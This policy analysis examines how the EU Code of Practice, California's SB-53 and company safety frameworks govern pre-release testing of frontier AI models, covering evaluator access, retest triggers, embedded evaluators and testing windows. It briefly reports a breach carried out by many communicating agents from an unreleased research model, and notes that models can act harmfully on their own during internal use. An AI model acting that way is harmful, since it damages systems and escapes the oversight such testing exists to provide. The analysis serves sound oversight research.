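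The Code's examples of adequate access include a model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. These examples seem more demanding than Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code. They think black-box access with minimal information might meet its lowest standard, "best practice", and suggest such access for minor updates and low-risk models. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the Code but disagree about what access it requires.

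#### Computing, severity and realism

The rules on elicitation require developers to use state-of-the-art methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adjusting a model's compute, tools and fine-tuning as examples. A low token limit would be hard to defend under these rules if real attackers could easily pay for more tokens.

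For severity, the Code requires scenarios for each large-scale risk but lets developers decide how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. Developers then compare the risk with tiers that have built-in safety margins, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A margin has to last until the next full test. If the time horizon of the strongest models doubles every 89 days, a margin meant to last six months must allow for a fourfold increase.

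The Code also directs developers to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it when it is used. METR (2025) lists further elements in framework text that follows the Code, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and standards for judging whether results hold outside the test. These provisions would cover an agent that can run code and see its errors. It is less clear that they would lead a developer to test hundreds of agents that can communicate, as in the Hugging Face breach.

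The Code lets developers use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. This permits rule-out tests, though "conclusively" is a high standard.

#### When to test again

The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Developers must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a larger run budget or a new tool.

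The choice of trigger matters because a model can become more capable without more training, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic changed its scaffold. That change would not have set off a trigger based only on training compute, but it could have set off one based on new tools.

But the lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Their results can prompt a full assessment, so if a light test is too weak to detect a problem, the developer may not run the stronger test that would have revealed it. Developers could reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for moving to a full assessment, though this would produce more false alarms.

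Developers must review their safety framework, the policy that contains their thresholds and procedures, at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Models improve too quickly to rely mainly on the annual review. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any so far. This requirement is more useful because, if the estimates are reasonably accurate, evaluators can start building harder tests before the testing window opens.

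A developer may confirm its first framework as late as two weeks before release. Evaluators who start four weeks before release could therefore be halfway through before the developer has settled which results would matter.

### American law and voluntary frameworks

American developers have often voluntarily given the government early access to their models. OpenAI, for example, let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test o3's cyber and biological abilities before release. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models in internal use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

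This may encourage vague promises, because a company that gives outside evaluators ten business days has plainly broken a promise of 20, but can argue that it kept a promise of "appropriate" time.

The study found plenty of such wording when it graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important actions such as pausing development. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which suggests they plan to retest mainly for dangers already on their lists. Some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

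The scores are low partly because the standard came from industries with decades of experience, such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored only 54%, but that is three times the median, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. The grades cover only written commitments, and a company may test more often than it promises. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study.

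### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. An early example, METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, began before that promise.

Embedded evaluators don't have to relearn a company's systems for every model, and they can prepare tests while a model is still in training, so a short window before release does less harm. But Anthropic could still redact METR's findings, so outsiders depend on the evaluators' judgement. Evaluators who spend months with a company may also become reluctant to criticise it, especially if it decides whether they can return. Companies could reduce that risk by agreeing the length of access in advance and letting evaluators publish their overall conclusion without approval.

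### The cost of waiting

Longer testing periods delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. Charnock and colleagues add that developers have to supervise evaluators for longer, and that a model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators test a different version from the one released. A developer that tests for longer than its competitors may also lose users to them. The eight people who spoke about OpenAI's shorter tests attributed them to this competitive pressure.

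A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that evaluators would find it, if it exists, 60% of the time in one week and 90% of the time in four. The extra three weeks would let them find a danger they would otherwise have missed in 1.5% of cases (0.05 × 0.3). The delay is worthwhile if finding the danger before release prevents harm at least 67 times as bad as the delay. For a minor update with a 0.5% chance of a new dangerous ability, the harm would have to be at least 667 times as bad.

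These figures are invented, but the comparison supports long windows for large jumps in ability and short ones for small updates. The case for waiting is strongest when a developer plans to let anyone download the model, because the developer cannot withdraw it or add safeguards later. A developer that keeps control of the model can give a few trusted partners access while evaluators continue testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for cyber defence. This lets some defenders benefit earlier, though the partners' use still carries some risk.

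### Models in use before any test

In January 2025, METR objected to making release the main deadline for safety tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with products such as cars, which mainly endanger their customers and pose a risk to few people while locked in a factory. Even when a model is kept inside a company, someone can steal it or an employee can misuse it. The model can also act harmfully on its own or help build a stronger model.

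The Hugging Face breach later supported this argument. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a 20-day test just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

A longer testing window reduces internal use of an untested model only if testing starts earlier. Suppose a company begins using a model as soon as training ends and plans to release it 60 days later. If testing takes the last 10 days, staff use an untested model for 50 days. If testing takes the last 28 days, they do so for 32. But if the company still starts testing on day 50 and postpones the release to make room for a longer window, staff still use an untested model for 50 days.

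The company could instead test the model before giving staff broad access to it. That would slow its research, and a full 20-day evaluation of every experimental model would be impractical. A quick test of each major checkpoint, followed by a full one if the result is worrying, seems a better compromise. The o3 system card also suggests testing during development, because outsiders can give only limited assurance by testing a fully trained model.
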